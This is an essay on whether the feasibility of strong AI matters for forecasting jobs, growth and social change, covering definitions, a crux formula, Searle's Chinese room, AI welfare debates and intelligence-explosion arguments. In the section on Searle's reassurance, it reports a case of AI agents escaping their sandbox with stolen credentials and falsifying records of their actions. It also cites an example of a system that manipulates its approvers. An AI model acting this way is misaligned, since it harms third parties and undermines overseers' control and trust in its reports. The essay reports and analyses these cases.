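# Whether the feasibility of strong AI matters for predicting social transformation

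## What strong AI means, and when its feasibility would matter to a forecast

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at virtually everything they can do. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build it and, if so, when. Their disagreement matters outside computer science because many forecasts about jobs, economic growth and political power include an assumption about whether or when strong AI will be built. Other forecasts of large change don't, or seem not to, and readers often can't easily tell which kind they are reading.

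Suppose a planner in 2026 needs to know what work will look like in 2045 to decide how many nurses and accountants to train, which technical colleges to expand, and how far a pension scheme can rely on payroll contributions from people who are now thirty. One adviser says that the answer depends entirely on strong AI, so the planner should first find out whether it is feasible. Another says that the colleges will need rebuilding either way. If the first adviser is right, the planner has a problem, because nobody will settle the feasibility of strong AI before the next budget. Which adviser is right depends largely on what each means by strong AI, what each counts as a change in society, and a calculation that neither has done.

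### Three meanings of the term

The phrase "strong AI" comes from the philosophy of mind, where it had little to do with jobs. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished weak AI, the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, from strong AI, the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". Under the strong claim, the computer literally understands things, and its program also explains how people understand them. Searle objected only to this claim, using a thought experiment (the Chinese room) in which the program's answers are as good as a native speaker's.

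Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig reworded the pair in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their AI textbook. Their weak AI hypothesis is that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and their strong AI hypothesis is that machines that do so are actually thinking. They add that most AI researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and don't care about the strong one. This wording can mislead readers of forecasts. A machine that did every job in the economy but had no inner life would confirm only the weak hypothesis, yet most forecasters today would call it strong AI. It helps to use "strong AI" for performance and "strong AI in Searle's sense" where the machine's mind is the issue.

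In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of the field, proposed measuring AI's performance with an "employment test" that a labor planner could use almost as it stands. AI passes when programs can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces Nilsson's sample of 22 occupations, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, financial examiner, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. In reply, he asked what else they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

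Nilsson later softened the test to measure whether we can automate the jobs, whether or not anyone does, according to *What is AGI?* (2013) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Nilsson pointed out that many of today's jobs will disappear for other reasons anyway, as the making of buggy whips did. MIRI suggested turning the test into a list of important jobs with a vocational exam for each, but conceded that this would be a little unfair, because probably no single human could pass a long list of such exams.

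AI of this breadth is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but definitions of the term differ. *AGI*, a short briefing by METR, an organization that evaluates what AI systems can do, lists several. The earliest dates from 1997 and describes systems usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR itself uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complicated projects that run for months.

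These definitions give different results when applied to Nilsson's 22 occupations. A system could satisfy METR's definition without changing the jobs of the dishwasher, the roofer's helper or the home health aide. It could satisfy OpenAI's, which covers only "most" work, and still leave many less common kinds of work to people. OpenAI's more recent statement of purpose, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI. A planner would therefore learn little from an announcement that a company had "reached AGI" without a definition of the term.

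Price matters as well. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, distinguishes AI that can do what a human does at any cost from AI that can do it at human cost. A system that did everything a nurse does but cost ten billion dollars a year to run would change how governments and the public thought about the future, but it would not replace any nurses. AI Impacts holds that the second kind, which is as cheap as a person and usable in the same places, is the relevant one for job losses and very fast growth. For most of the planner's purposes, then, strong AI has to be competitively priced.

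The remaining sense of the term is a machine far beyond people, usually called superintelligence. The boundary between this and human breadth is blurry. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an essay on AI policy, argues that "human level" is ill-defined because people differ widely at any given kind of cognitive work and a machine's profile of abilities need not resemble a person's. The essay therefore grades systems as "human-competitive" if they work at an average human level, "expert-competitive" if they do most tasks as an expert would, full AGI if they perform essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and superintelligence if they outperform the collective expertise of humanity. No single person meets the essay's standard for full AGI. AI Impacts makes a similar point, that a machine at least as good as a person at every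 skill would be much better than a person at many of them. So the first system to pass Nilsson's test in full would probably already look superhuman, and predictions about "human-level" machines may start to come true before any machine technically qualifies.

Other definitions are unhelpful to forecasters for a different reason, because they define AI by its effects. METR lists two of these, AI that generates $100 billion in profits and AI that brings 10 percent annual growth in world output, along with the related idea of transformative AI, which is defined by the scale of the social change it causes. These definitions may work well in a contract or a speech, but if AGI means whatever produces 10 percent growth, then "AGI would transform the economy" is true by definition and predicts nothing. To ask whether strong AI matters to a forecast, a forecaster has to define it by what it can do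 and leave the consequences open.

### Possible in principle, or here by 2045

"Feasible" is as ambiguous as "strong". Russell and Norvig show how little it can take for AI to be possible in principle. If AI is defined as the search for the best program on a given machine, then it is possible, because a machine with k bits of storage can hold exactly 2^k programs, one of them must be the best, and testing them all would find it. For k = 1,000, enough storage for about two lines of text, there are around 10^301 programs, and nobody will ever test them all. Russell and Norvig are half joking, and they know the argument shows only that a best program exists, not that it is any good, let alone as good as a person.

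The planner's horizon is nineteen years, ending in 2045. A sound proof that strong AI is impossible would be very useful because it would rule out strong AI within that period, but a sound proof that it is possible would be nearly useless because it might still be a century away. People who argue about feasibility often confuse whether strong AI is possible with whether it will exist within a given period at a price low enough to matter. A forecast with a date in it depends on the second question.

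### Three stages between a working system and a changed society

Even if we knew exactly when strong AI would arrive, we would not know when it would change society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND, divides the path to social change into three stages. First, a capability *exists*, most likely inside the company that developed it. Next comes *deployment*, when people build it into widely used products and workflows. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, labor markets, national security or the balance between states become measurable at a significant scale. (Language models drafted most of the report's text, which the researchers directed and checked.)

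Forecasts often seem to disagree because they are about different stages. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, and economists tend to forecast its economic effects. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major impact on labor until 2045 may both be right. The distinction also appears in surveys of AI researchers, where the definition of high-level machine intelligence, as quoted by AI Impacts, includes the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

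The length of the gap between stages is uncertain. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector trailed the first adoption by two to four decades. If that lag carried over, a system that first existed in 2030 would show up in productivity statistics between 2050 and 2070, and the planner could mostly ignore it. Sarma and colleagues warn against applying the precedent so directly, because software can spread through the cloud almost instantly (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch) and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. The user count is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because signing up for a chatbot takes a minute, while rebuilding a hospital's routines around one takes much longer.

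Which stage to watch depends on the decision. A dangerous capability, in cyberattack or biology for instance, can matter before anyone deploys it widely, so security officials have reason to act when it first exists. Training and pension policy can respond to changes in the labor market, which gives more time to observe and adjust. In 2024 wargames cited by Sarma and colleagues, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

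### Transformation by size, speed or kind

"Transformation" can refer to the size of a change or to its speed. Holden Karnofsky's definition, which Sarma and colleagues quote, is about size and requires a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The AI researcher Paul Christiano focuses on speed, calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any world economic growth on record.

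Defining transformation by size and defining it by speed can give different answers, even over a horizon as short as the planner's. An economy that grows at 3 percent a year from 2026 will be about 1.75 times as large by 2045, and one that grows at 10 percent a year will be about 6.1 times as large. If growth stays at 3 percent until 2043 and then jumps to 10, the economy will be only about twice its original size by 2045, close to what it would have been without the jump, but anyone who defines transformation by speed would say it had begun.

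"Transformation" can also mean a change of *kind*, in who does the work and who receives the income. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the Foresight Institute quotes, complained that economists ignore a scenario technologists find plausible in the long run, in which machines do almost all jobs for less than it costs to keep a human alive and so receive almost all income. The Institute responds with comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything, so long as their relative strengths differ. The principle is sound, but it guarantees only that some trade will be worthwhile. It doesn't determine people's wages, which were Hanson's concern. A society could keep nearly everyone employed and still change in kind if most people lived on something other than their pay.

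### When feasibility is a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's forecast. Sarma and colleagues find three cruxes behind the disagreements over AGI timelines: whether more computing power and data will be enough to reach AGI with current methods, how quickly AGI-level abilities would spread through the economy, and how quickly those abilities would keep improving. The same idea applies to a planner who wants to forecast social change rather than the date of AGI, and it can be defined precisely using probability.

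Let T be some social outcome by 2045. Let S be the statement that strong AI is feasible within that period, and let p be the chance that S is true. The forecast for T is then an average over the two cases:

P(T) = p · P(T given S) + (1 − p) · P(T given not S)

If the planner learns that S is true, the forecast rises to P(T given S), an increase of (1 − p) times the gap between the two conditional chances. If the planner learns that S is false, the forecast falls by p times the same gap. Whether strong AI is a crux therefore depends on both the gap and how uncertain the planner was to begin with. If the gap is small, learning the answer would barely change the forecast, even for someone deeply uncertain about strong AI.

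Here is an example with invented numbers, which serve only to show how the formula works. Put p at 0.5.

| Outcome by 2045 | Chance if strong AI is feasible | Chance if it is not | Forecast now | Change on learning the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.35 up or down |
| Large job displacement | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.05 up or down |

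Whether strong AI is feasible makes a big difference to the forecast for the first outcome but hardly any to the second, since on these numbers ordinary automation displaces a lot of workers anyway. Both of the planner's advisers could be right, one about the growth of the whole economy and the other about the colleges.

The planner is unlikely to get a certain answer, but partial evidence works the same way. If some result raises p from 0.5 to 0.6, each forecast moves by 0.1 times its gap, or 0.07 for the first outcome and 0.01 for the second. This assumes that the evidence bears on the outcome only through S. A breakthrough in cheap robotics would violate that assumption, because it would make job displacement more likely even if strong AI never came.

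If someone is already confident that strong AI is feasible, refutation would change their forecast much more than confirmation would. Someone with p at 0.9 puts the chance of industrial-scale change at 0.73. Confirmation would raise that by 0.07, and refutation would lower it by 0.63.

The formula also shows why possibility in principle is a poor crux. Suppose the planner is 95 percent sure that strong AI is possible in principle and, if it is, gives even odds that it arrives by 2045. With the same conditional chances as before, the forecast for industrial-scale change is about 0.43. A proof that strong AI is possible in principle would raise it to 0.45, while reliable news that strong AI would arrive in time would raise it to 0.8. The answer to the philosophical question would change the forecast much only if strong AI were proved impossible, which would lower it to 0.1.

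All of this depends on P(T given not S), the chance of the outcome in a world without strong AI, and people have been bad at guessing what is possible in such a world. MIRI recounts that in 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought whoever devised a successful chess machine would have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor. As late as 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of ultra-intelligent machines. Machines later beat the best human players without anything like general intelligence. Google's early driverless cars relied on what MIRI calls "cheats", such as a precise map of almost every road, made in advance. In each case, an achievement that had looked like proof of strong AI turned out not to need it. This is some reason to set P(T given not S) higher than we intuitively would, at least for outcomes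 that depend on particular tasks. It is a much weaker reason for outcomes that would need machines to do everything.

A stricter definition also makes feasibility matter less to a forecast. If S requires machines to do every job, "not S" includes worlds in which they do 95 percent of them, where plenty of upheaval could happen. OpenAI, whose definition of AGI requires machines to do only "most" work, wrote in its charter that it expected broad societal impact before AGI.

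The four main positions in the debate amount to different guesses about these quantities. Writers who see strong AI as decisive think the gap is wide for nearly every important outcome, because only a machine that can replace people in all kinds of work, including AI research, would break the past pattern of growth. Others hold that automation will transform society with or without strong AI, so P(T given not S) is already high. Those who stress adoption expect firms, regulators and institutions to determine the speed of change, which keeps even P(T given S) modest for a date as near as 2045. Others hold that strong AI is infeasible, which puts p close to zero and, in their view, undermines the largest forecasts.

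## Whether it matters that machines have minds

Philosophers have argued for more than forty years about strong AI in Searle's sense, a programmed computer that really has a mind. For most purposes, planners don't need to wait for them to agree, and Searle's own thought experiment helps explain why.

### The Chinese room

Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank, a Yale researcher, that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burnt, the program could answer that the man hadn't eaten the hamburger, although this wasn't in the story. Enthusiasts claimed that the program understood the story. Searle tested this claim by imagining himself doing the program's work by hand.

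Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him two more batches, along with rules in English for matching symbols purely by their shapes and choosing which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the three batches are background knowledge, a story and some questions, that the rules are a program, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

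One objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. A defender can say that the man would then contain a second subsystem that does understand it. Searle thought this assumed what his opponents had to prove. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does. But he claimed that an artificial mind would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and that no program supplies these by itself.

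### Why minds drop out of most forecasts

Both sides of this dispute accept that the room's answers are perfect. If the man sold them, his customers would get exactly what a native speaker would provide, and a native speaker who charged more would lose business. In practice, a man leafing through a rulebook would be far too slow, but speed is also part of performance. Likewise, a drone that finds its target does the same damage whether or not it experiences anything. Richard and Daniel Susskind make the related point that professionals' clients want an outcome and don't much mind how they get it.

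In terms of the formula for cruxes, let S again be the statement that strong AI is feasible by 2045, and let M be the statement that such systems have minds. The claim of irrelevance is that, for outcomes T such as job losses or growth,

P(T given S and M) = P(T given S and not M)

With no gap between the two chances, M can't be a crux for these outcomes.

Russell and Norvig reported that most AI researchers don't care whether machines have minds. In *Philosophical Foundations*, they compare the question to asking whether machines can fly or swim. English speakers say that airplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and this usage makes no difference to engineers or passengers. Alan Turing similarly granted in 1950 that consciousness was mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve that mystery before asking what machines could do.

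Engineers may be indifferent to whether machines have minds because they have little interest in philosophy, but that can't explain why David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, also sets the question aside in his forecast. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) argues that human-level AI would probably lead to AI far beyond that level. To avoid Searle's objection, Chalmers defined intelligence as behavior and dispositions to behave, measured by a system's physical outputs. He wrote that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs "will have a transformative impact on the rest of the world", whether or not they are truly conscious. Chalmers thinks Searle is wrong and that a machine which duplicated the brain's computational structure would also have a mind, but his forecast doesn't depend on this.

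This reasoning assumes identical behavior, but perhaps a machine without experience could never behave like a good therapist. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about this possibility in May 2024. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. No majority of the researchers thought this about any ability on the list. A poll can't settle who is right, but the planner doesn't need the answer. If therapy does require experience, machines without it will be worse therapists, and that will show up in trials and in what clients are willing to pay. Arguments that machines can never match human ability are a separate matter, because they predict a difference in behavior.

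### Searle's reassurance about superintelligence

In 2014 Searle reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines much more capable than people might destroy us. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes Searle's reply that such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle agreed that appropriate behavior is enough for flying airplanes or winning at chess, whether or not the computer is conscious. But he argued that a malicious superintelligence would need real malice, which is impossible without consciousness.

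This position rested on Searle's view of computation. Some things, such as mountains, exist whatever anyone thinks of them, while others, such as money, exist only because people treat them in a certain way. The communication scholar Ned O'Gorman explains in *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014) that Searle put the information and computation in machines in the same class as money. Conscious people interpret what a computer's circuits do as calculating or deciding, but on this view the machine has no beliefs or desires of its own to act on. Searle accepted that a conscious programmer could still build robots that killed everyone in sight.

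If Searle is right, forecasts of catastrophe, at least, depend on whether machines can be conscious. Bill Hibbard, who writes on the ethics of AI, thought that Searle had this backwards and that the danger lies in what a machine does. He gave the example of a system that, without any malice, learns to secure approval for its actions by modifying the people who approve them. *Searle vs Bostrom crucial considerations for EA AI work*, an online forum discussion, includes one contributor's narrower reply that Searle hadn't shown computers to lack "motivation" in the sense Bostrom's argument requires.

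That sense is quite thin. A chess program doesn't want to win in any way Searle would accept, but it picks the moves that lead to winning, blocks its opponent's plans and beats people trying hard to stop it. Searle conceded all of this. To keep his reassurance, he would need to explain why a machine without desires can defeat a resisting human at chess but could never do so at anything else. The machine's lack of consciousness doesn't seem to explain the difference. The reply shows only that the lack of a mind is no reason for comfort. It leaves open whether anyone will build machines with dangerous goals, and how capable they would be.

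In *No Ghost in the Machine*, Halpern also takes comfort in machines' lack of thought. He calls fears of a robot takeover baseless because computers only execute what people have told them to do. But he adds that this is not necessarily what people *want* them to do, and that a system with enough layers of processing may surprise even its designer. People who worry about advanced AI are largely worried about that, so Halpern comes close to conceding that the danger does not depend on machines having minds. He argues more convincingly that blame must rest with programmers and commanders, because a program has no judgment of its own.

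*A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) describes a real case in which some 1,200 AI agents were told only to maximize their score on a benchmark. The agents set up a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, used stolen credentials and an undisclosed software flaw to break out onto the live internet, and falsified records of what they had done. Whether the agents really wanted a higher score made no difference to the owners of the servers they broke into. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is as certain as Searle that AI systems have no feelings or motivations of their own, but he still calls controlling them an immense challenge.

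### What people believe about chatbots

People often respond to more than what a system does, contrary to what the argument has assumed so far. Russell and Norvig note that chemists accepted artificial urea as urea, but a wine chemically identical to Château Latour would not be Château Latour, because it was made in the wrong place. People care about pedigree in companions even more than in wine. Someone who wants a friend to like them will care whether the liking is real, even if the conversation would be the same word for word. What they do depends on what they believe about the machine, whether or not the belief is true.

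Estimates of how many people believe machines have minds vary widely. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) cites a 2024 University of Waterloo survey in which 67 percent of 300 Americans attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that only 17 percent of 1,344 American adults thought in November 2026 that some current AIs were sentient. Much of the difference probably comes from the wording, since it is much easier to grant an AI "some degree" of consciousness than to call it sentient. The second survey is better for tracking a trend because it has a larger, nationally representative sample and uses the same questions in each wave.

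The figure was 18 percent in 2021, before ChatGPT, so that trend is nearly flat. Chatbot use has grown enormously since then, and frequent users in the Waterloo survey were more likely to see a mind in the chatbot, so we might have expected belief to climb more. Sentience Institute found people attributing more emotion to AI between 2021 and 2023, but by 2026 those answers had fallen back to their 2021 level.

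Dreksler and colleagues asked for probabilities instead of a yes or no. These are the median answers to the version of the question that fixed the date:

| Chance that an AI system has subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |

Both groups also said how confident they would have to be before giving an AI at least some moral consideration. The median was 65 percent for researchers and 67 percent for the public. The public's median forecast for 2100 is below its threshold, and the researchers' is just above theirs. But the public's average estimate for 2024 was 16 percent, more than three times its median, so some respondents must have given very high odds. A campaign for AI rights could start with them long before the typical voter could be persuaded.

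### Law and relationships

Suleyman was already worried about such campaigns in 2025. He warned that people would mistake AI that merely seems conscious for AI that is conscious, and demand rights on its behalf. He called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous" (quoted by Dreksler and colleagues). Although he thinks the belief that machines are conscious is false, he predicts in his 2026 essay that it will rupture existing political and ethical frameworks if it takes hold.

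Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, without waiting for a scientific finding about machine consciousness. Legal personhood doesn't logically depend on such a finding, since companies are legal persons and are not generally thought to be conscious.

Public opinion currently leans toward restricting AI more than giving it rights. In the Sentience Institute's 2026 survey, 69 percent supported a ban on creating sentient AI and 85 percent wanted AI to be subservient to humans. Support for welfare standards for sentient AIs had fallen from 59 percent in 2021 to 51 percent. The 69 percent may not be a reliable guide for forecasters, though. When Dreksler and colleagues asked about a government ban on AI with subjective experience, only 31 percent of the public agreed and 41 percent disagreed. The surveys are two and a half years apart and worded differently,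 and support that varies this much may not last once legislators propose an actual bill.

It is harder to tell whether belief in machine minds matters for relationships, because people can grow attached to a chatbot without any theory of its mind. O'Gorman observed in 2014 that we often behave as though computers had beliefs and desires. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 69 percent of American adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. That is far more than the 17 percent who think any current AI is sentient, so most of those who expect this harm evidently don't think it requires a sentient machine. Belief may still affect how attached people become. The Sentience Institute found that as people attributed less feeling to AI, they also felt less socially connected to it, although such a correlation can't show which change caused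 the other.

### Minds as a reason for policy

Even if machine minds had no effect on events, they would affect how good or bad those events were. Two versions of 2045 could have the same growth, the same wages and the same number of AI systems at work, but in the first the systems feel nothing and in the second they suffer. Economic statistics would not distinguish them, but most people would say that the second had gone worse, and it might be much worse if the systems greatly outnumbered us. Chalmers leaves consciousness out of his forecast but brings it back for a similar reason when he discusses moving human minds onto computers. If the copies aren't conscious, a society that adopted the procedure would have killed its members while appearing to preserve them.

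A company that takes this possibility seriously may change what it does now. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward the company's Claude models, effective November 12. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes the exemptions, which cover ordinary frustration, such as swearing at Claude over a broken program, as well as pushback, research and dark creative themes, such as a torture scene in a novel. Anthropic enforces the ban partly by letting some models end a conversation as a last resort, an ability it introduced in August 2025. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) also allows the company to warn, suspend or cut off users who break its rules.

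Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude has a mind. In the constitution it uses to train Claude, the company says it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count morally, but considers the issue live enough to warrant caution. Caution is fairly easy to justify for a ban this narrow, because it barely inconveniences users and may prevent real harm if Claude does feel something.

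Suleyman has two main objections. He thinks consciousness very probably requires a living body, and that even calling the question uncertain is therefore misleading. He also thinks a system trained to believe it may have rights will be much harder to control. TechSpot reports that he answered "Not while I'm around" when asked on a podcast whether Microsoft would protect its models' feelings as Anthropic does.

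Suleyman's argument about control applies mainly to training. A company could forbid users to torment a model without telling the model that it might deserve protection, so the argument is much stronger against Anthropic's constitution than against its usage rule. The argument is also about behavior, since he expects trouble from what training teaches a model to do, even though he is sure the model has no inner life. The breakout he describes doesn't settle whether he is right, because those agents were pursuing a benchmark score and not their freedom.

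Suleyman also argues convincingly that Claude's expressions of uncertainty about its moral status are not evidence of a mind, because Anthropic trains Claude on a text that calls that status uncertain. The same reasoning applies to Claude Opus 4.6's estimate, reported by Goa, that it has a 15 to 20 percent chance of being conscious. Forecasters should give that estimate no weight as a measure of whether Claude is conscious, although it may well influence users who read it.

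Policies of this kind could eventually affect economic forecasts too. A law that limited an AI nurse's running hours, or forbade its owner to delete it, would make it more expensive, and strong AI must be cheap to replace anyone. Support for going that far is limited. Dreksler and colleagues found the least enthusiasm for granting conscious AI autonomy, political rights or claims on computing resources, although 49 percent of the public did favor the last of these, which included access to energy and maintenance. Given present opinion, the planner can ignore machine consciousness when estimating how many nurses to train by 2045.

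Officials who write family law or rules for companion chatbots have to consider whether machines have minds, but they need to track people's opinions on the question. In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, researchers and the public both gave a median chance of only 60 percent that we could tell if an AI system had subjective experience. If we can't tell, people will legislate according to what they believe about machine minds, and the truth will have little influence on the law.

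## The view that strong AI is the turning point

I. J. Good (1962) described how machines might take over designing machines. He proposed that engineers start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could then build one with the potential of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with the potential of the baby Newton for a little more money. They could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought this would set off "an explosive development in science".

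Three years later Good gave the idea its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He also forecast, in a passage quoted on organism.earth, that such a machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century and would "transform society in an unimaginable way". He was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on when the machine arrives.

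Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, took up the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He expected intelligence beyond the human level between 2005 and 2030, and compared its arrival to the rise of human life on Earth. He also described what would happen if Searle or other critics were right and no machine ever "woke up". In that case, engineers would eventually fail to keep up with the complexity of their own designs, and hardware would stop improving. People would have some very powerful computers and "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". They would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

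Vinge gives a different kind of forecast for each case. Strong AI is not quite the only way to reach the first case, since he thought computer networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology might also produce superhuman intelligence.

The best-known current version comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task within one year. The group predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. (When the scenario came out, 2027 was the group's single most likely year, and its median dates were somewhat later.)

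AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and co-authors, says its main disagreement with more skeptical forecasters is about self-improvement. Alexander and his co-authors expect AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years, and they think the resulting systems will make most claims about what AI can't do irrelevant. They don't expect a sudden jump, but they think continuous progress can still be steep, just as Mount Everest is steep even though every point on it is only slightly higher than the points a millimeter away.

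In all of these accounts, strong AI matters because it would end the economy's dependence on human workers and inventors, which earlier technology left in place. Machines have greatly multiplied what each worker can do. But workers who lost one task could find another that still needed a person, the workforce grew only as fast as families raised children, and inventions came only as fast as people could think of them.

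### Displaced workers have nowhere to go

Suppose software takes over bookkeeping. Bookkeeping gets cheaper, firms spend some of the savings on other things, such as financial advice, and some former bookkeepers become advisers. They can make this move because the bookkeeping software can't advise clients. If the software is strong AI, it can do both jobs, along with any new job that appears later. A former bookkeeper may still find work as an adviser, but if the software gives advice that is at least as good for two dollars an hour, the adviser can't charge much more than that.

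The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this forecast in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They call humans "a moving target" because, they argue, people will move to tasks that machines can't yet do as automation makes other tasks cheap. This is a reasonable reply to worries about AGI as OpenAI defines it, which is the definition they address, because it covers only "most" economically valuable work. The reply is much weaker for a machine that can do virtually everything, which would leave people hardly any tasks to move to.

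How fast people can retrain also matters. If a bookkeeper needs three years to retrain as an adviser and AI learns to give good advice in two, the bookkeeper will finish too late, even if there are always some jobs that AI can't do. This could happen well before strong AI exists. Vinge expected this and listed "*true* technological unemployment" among the symptoms of the approaching Singularity, with automation taking over higher and higher-level jobs. Strong AI would make the problem permanent, because no retraining program could teach people a new job before AI learned it.

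AI that did all office work but no physical work would be an intermediate case. Nursing and roofing would still need people, but displaced accountants would compete for those jobs. The planner might expand the nursing colleges to deal with a shortage, then find many applicants and falling pay instead.

### Labor that can be copied

Raising and training an accountant takes more than twenty years. Once a company has trained an AI system that does the same work, it can run another copy as soon as it has a spare computer. The workforce can then grow as fast as the supply of computing power, or faster if programmers find ways to run each copy with less of it.

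*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, estimates that effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms do about three times as much with the same hardware. The tenfold figure is the product of these three numbers, rounded down. After ten years at this rate, there could be ten billion AI systems for every one running today, more than the number of people alive.

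Nobody knows whether spending can keep growing like that for another decade. Even without that growth, the cost of running a given AI task would fall by about three quarters each year, according to Genewein and colleagues. A task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization" and think some degree of it is highly plausible even if AI gains no new abilities. They add that more advanced systems may need much more computing per copy, which would slow the growth of the AI workforce.

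So a company doesn't need strong AI to copy labor. It can already copy whatever today's systems do. But the remaining tasks then hold everything up, because a million copies of a system that does nine-tenths of a job still need people for the last tenth. With strong AI there is no last tenth, so output can grow along with the machines. (How badly such leftover tasks hold back an economy depends on growth equations that economists dispute.)

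*AI 2027* illustrates how little copying an AI achieves when it can do only part of the work. In March 2027 of this scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which is better than any human at coding. They match 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, or the labor of 1.5 million people. Yet OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as before, because coding is just one part of research and each extra coder adds less than the last. By September, the company has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and thinks about fifty times as fast as a person. The speed-up in algorithmic progress is now fiftyfold. Labor has grown about tenfold since March and the speed-up about twelvefold, whereas adding coders alone had achieved little. This is only a scenario, but it reflects the view that a wider range of abilities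 matters a great deal.

### The condition for an intelligence explosion

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not. Better AI speeds up research, but research uses up the easiest discoveries. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of discoveries that researchers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data. Progress therefore speeds up only if each gain in AI helps research more than it makes the next gain harder.

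Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, which rises as it takes less computing to train a model to a given level. (The computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.) Let R be the amount by which researchers improve A each year, and let C be the capability of the AI systems. Progress keeps accelerating, without more people or more computing, if

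(effect of A on R) + (effect of C on R) × (effect of A on C) > 1

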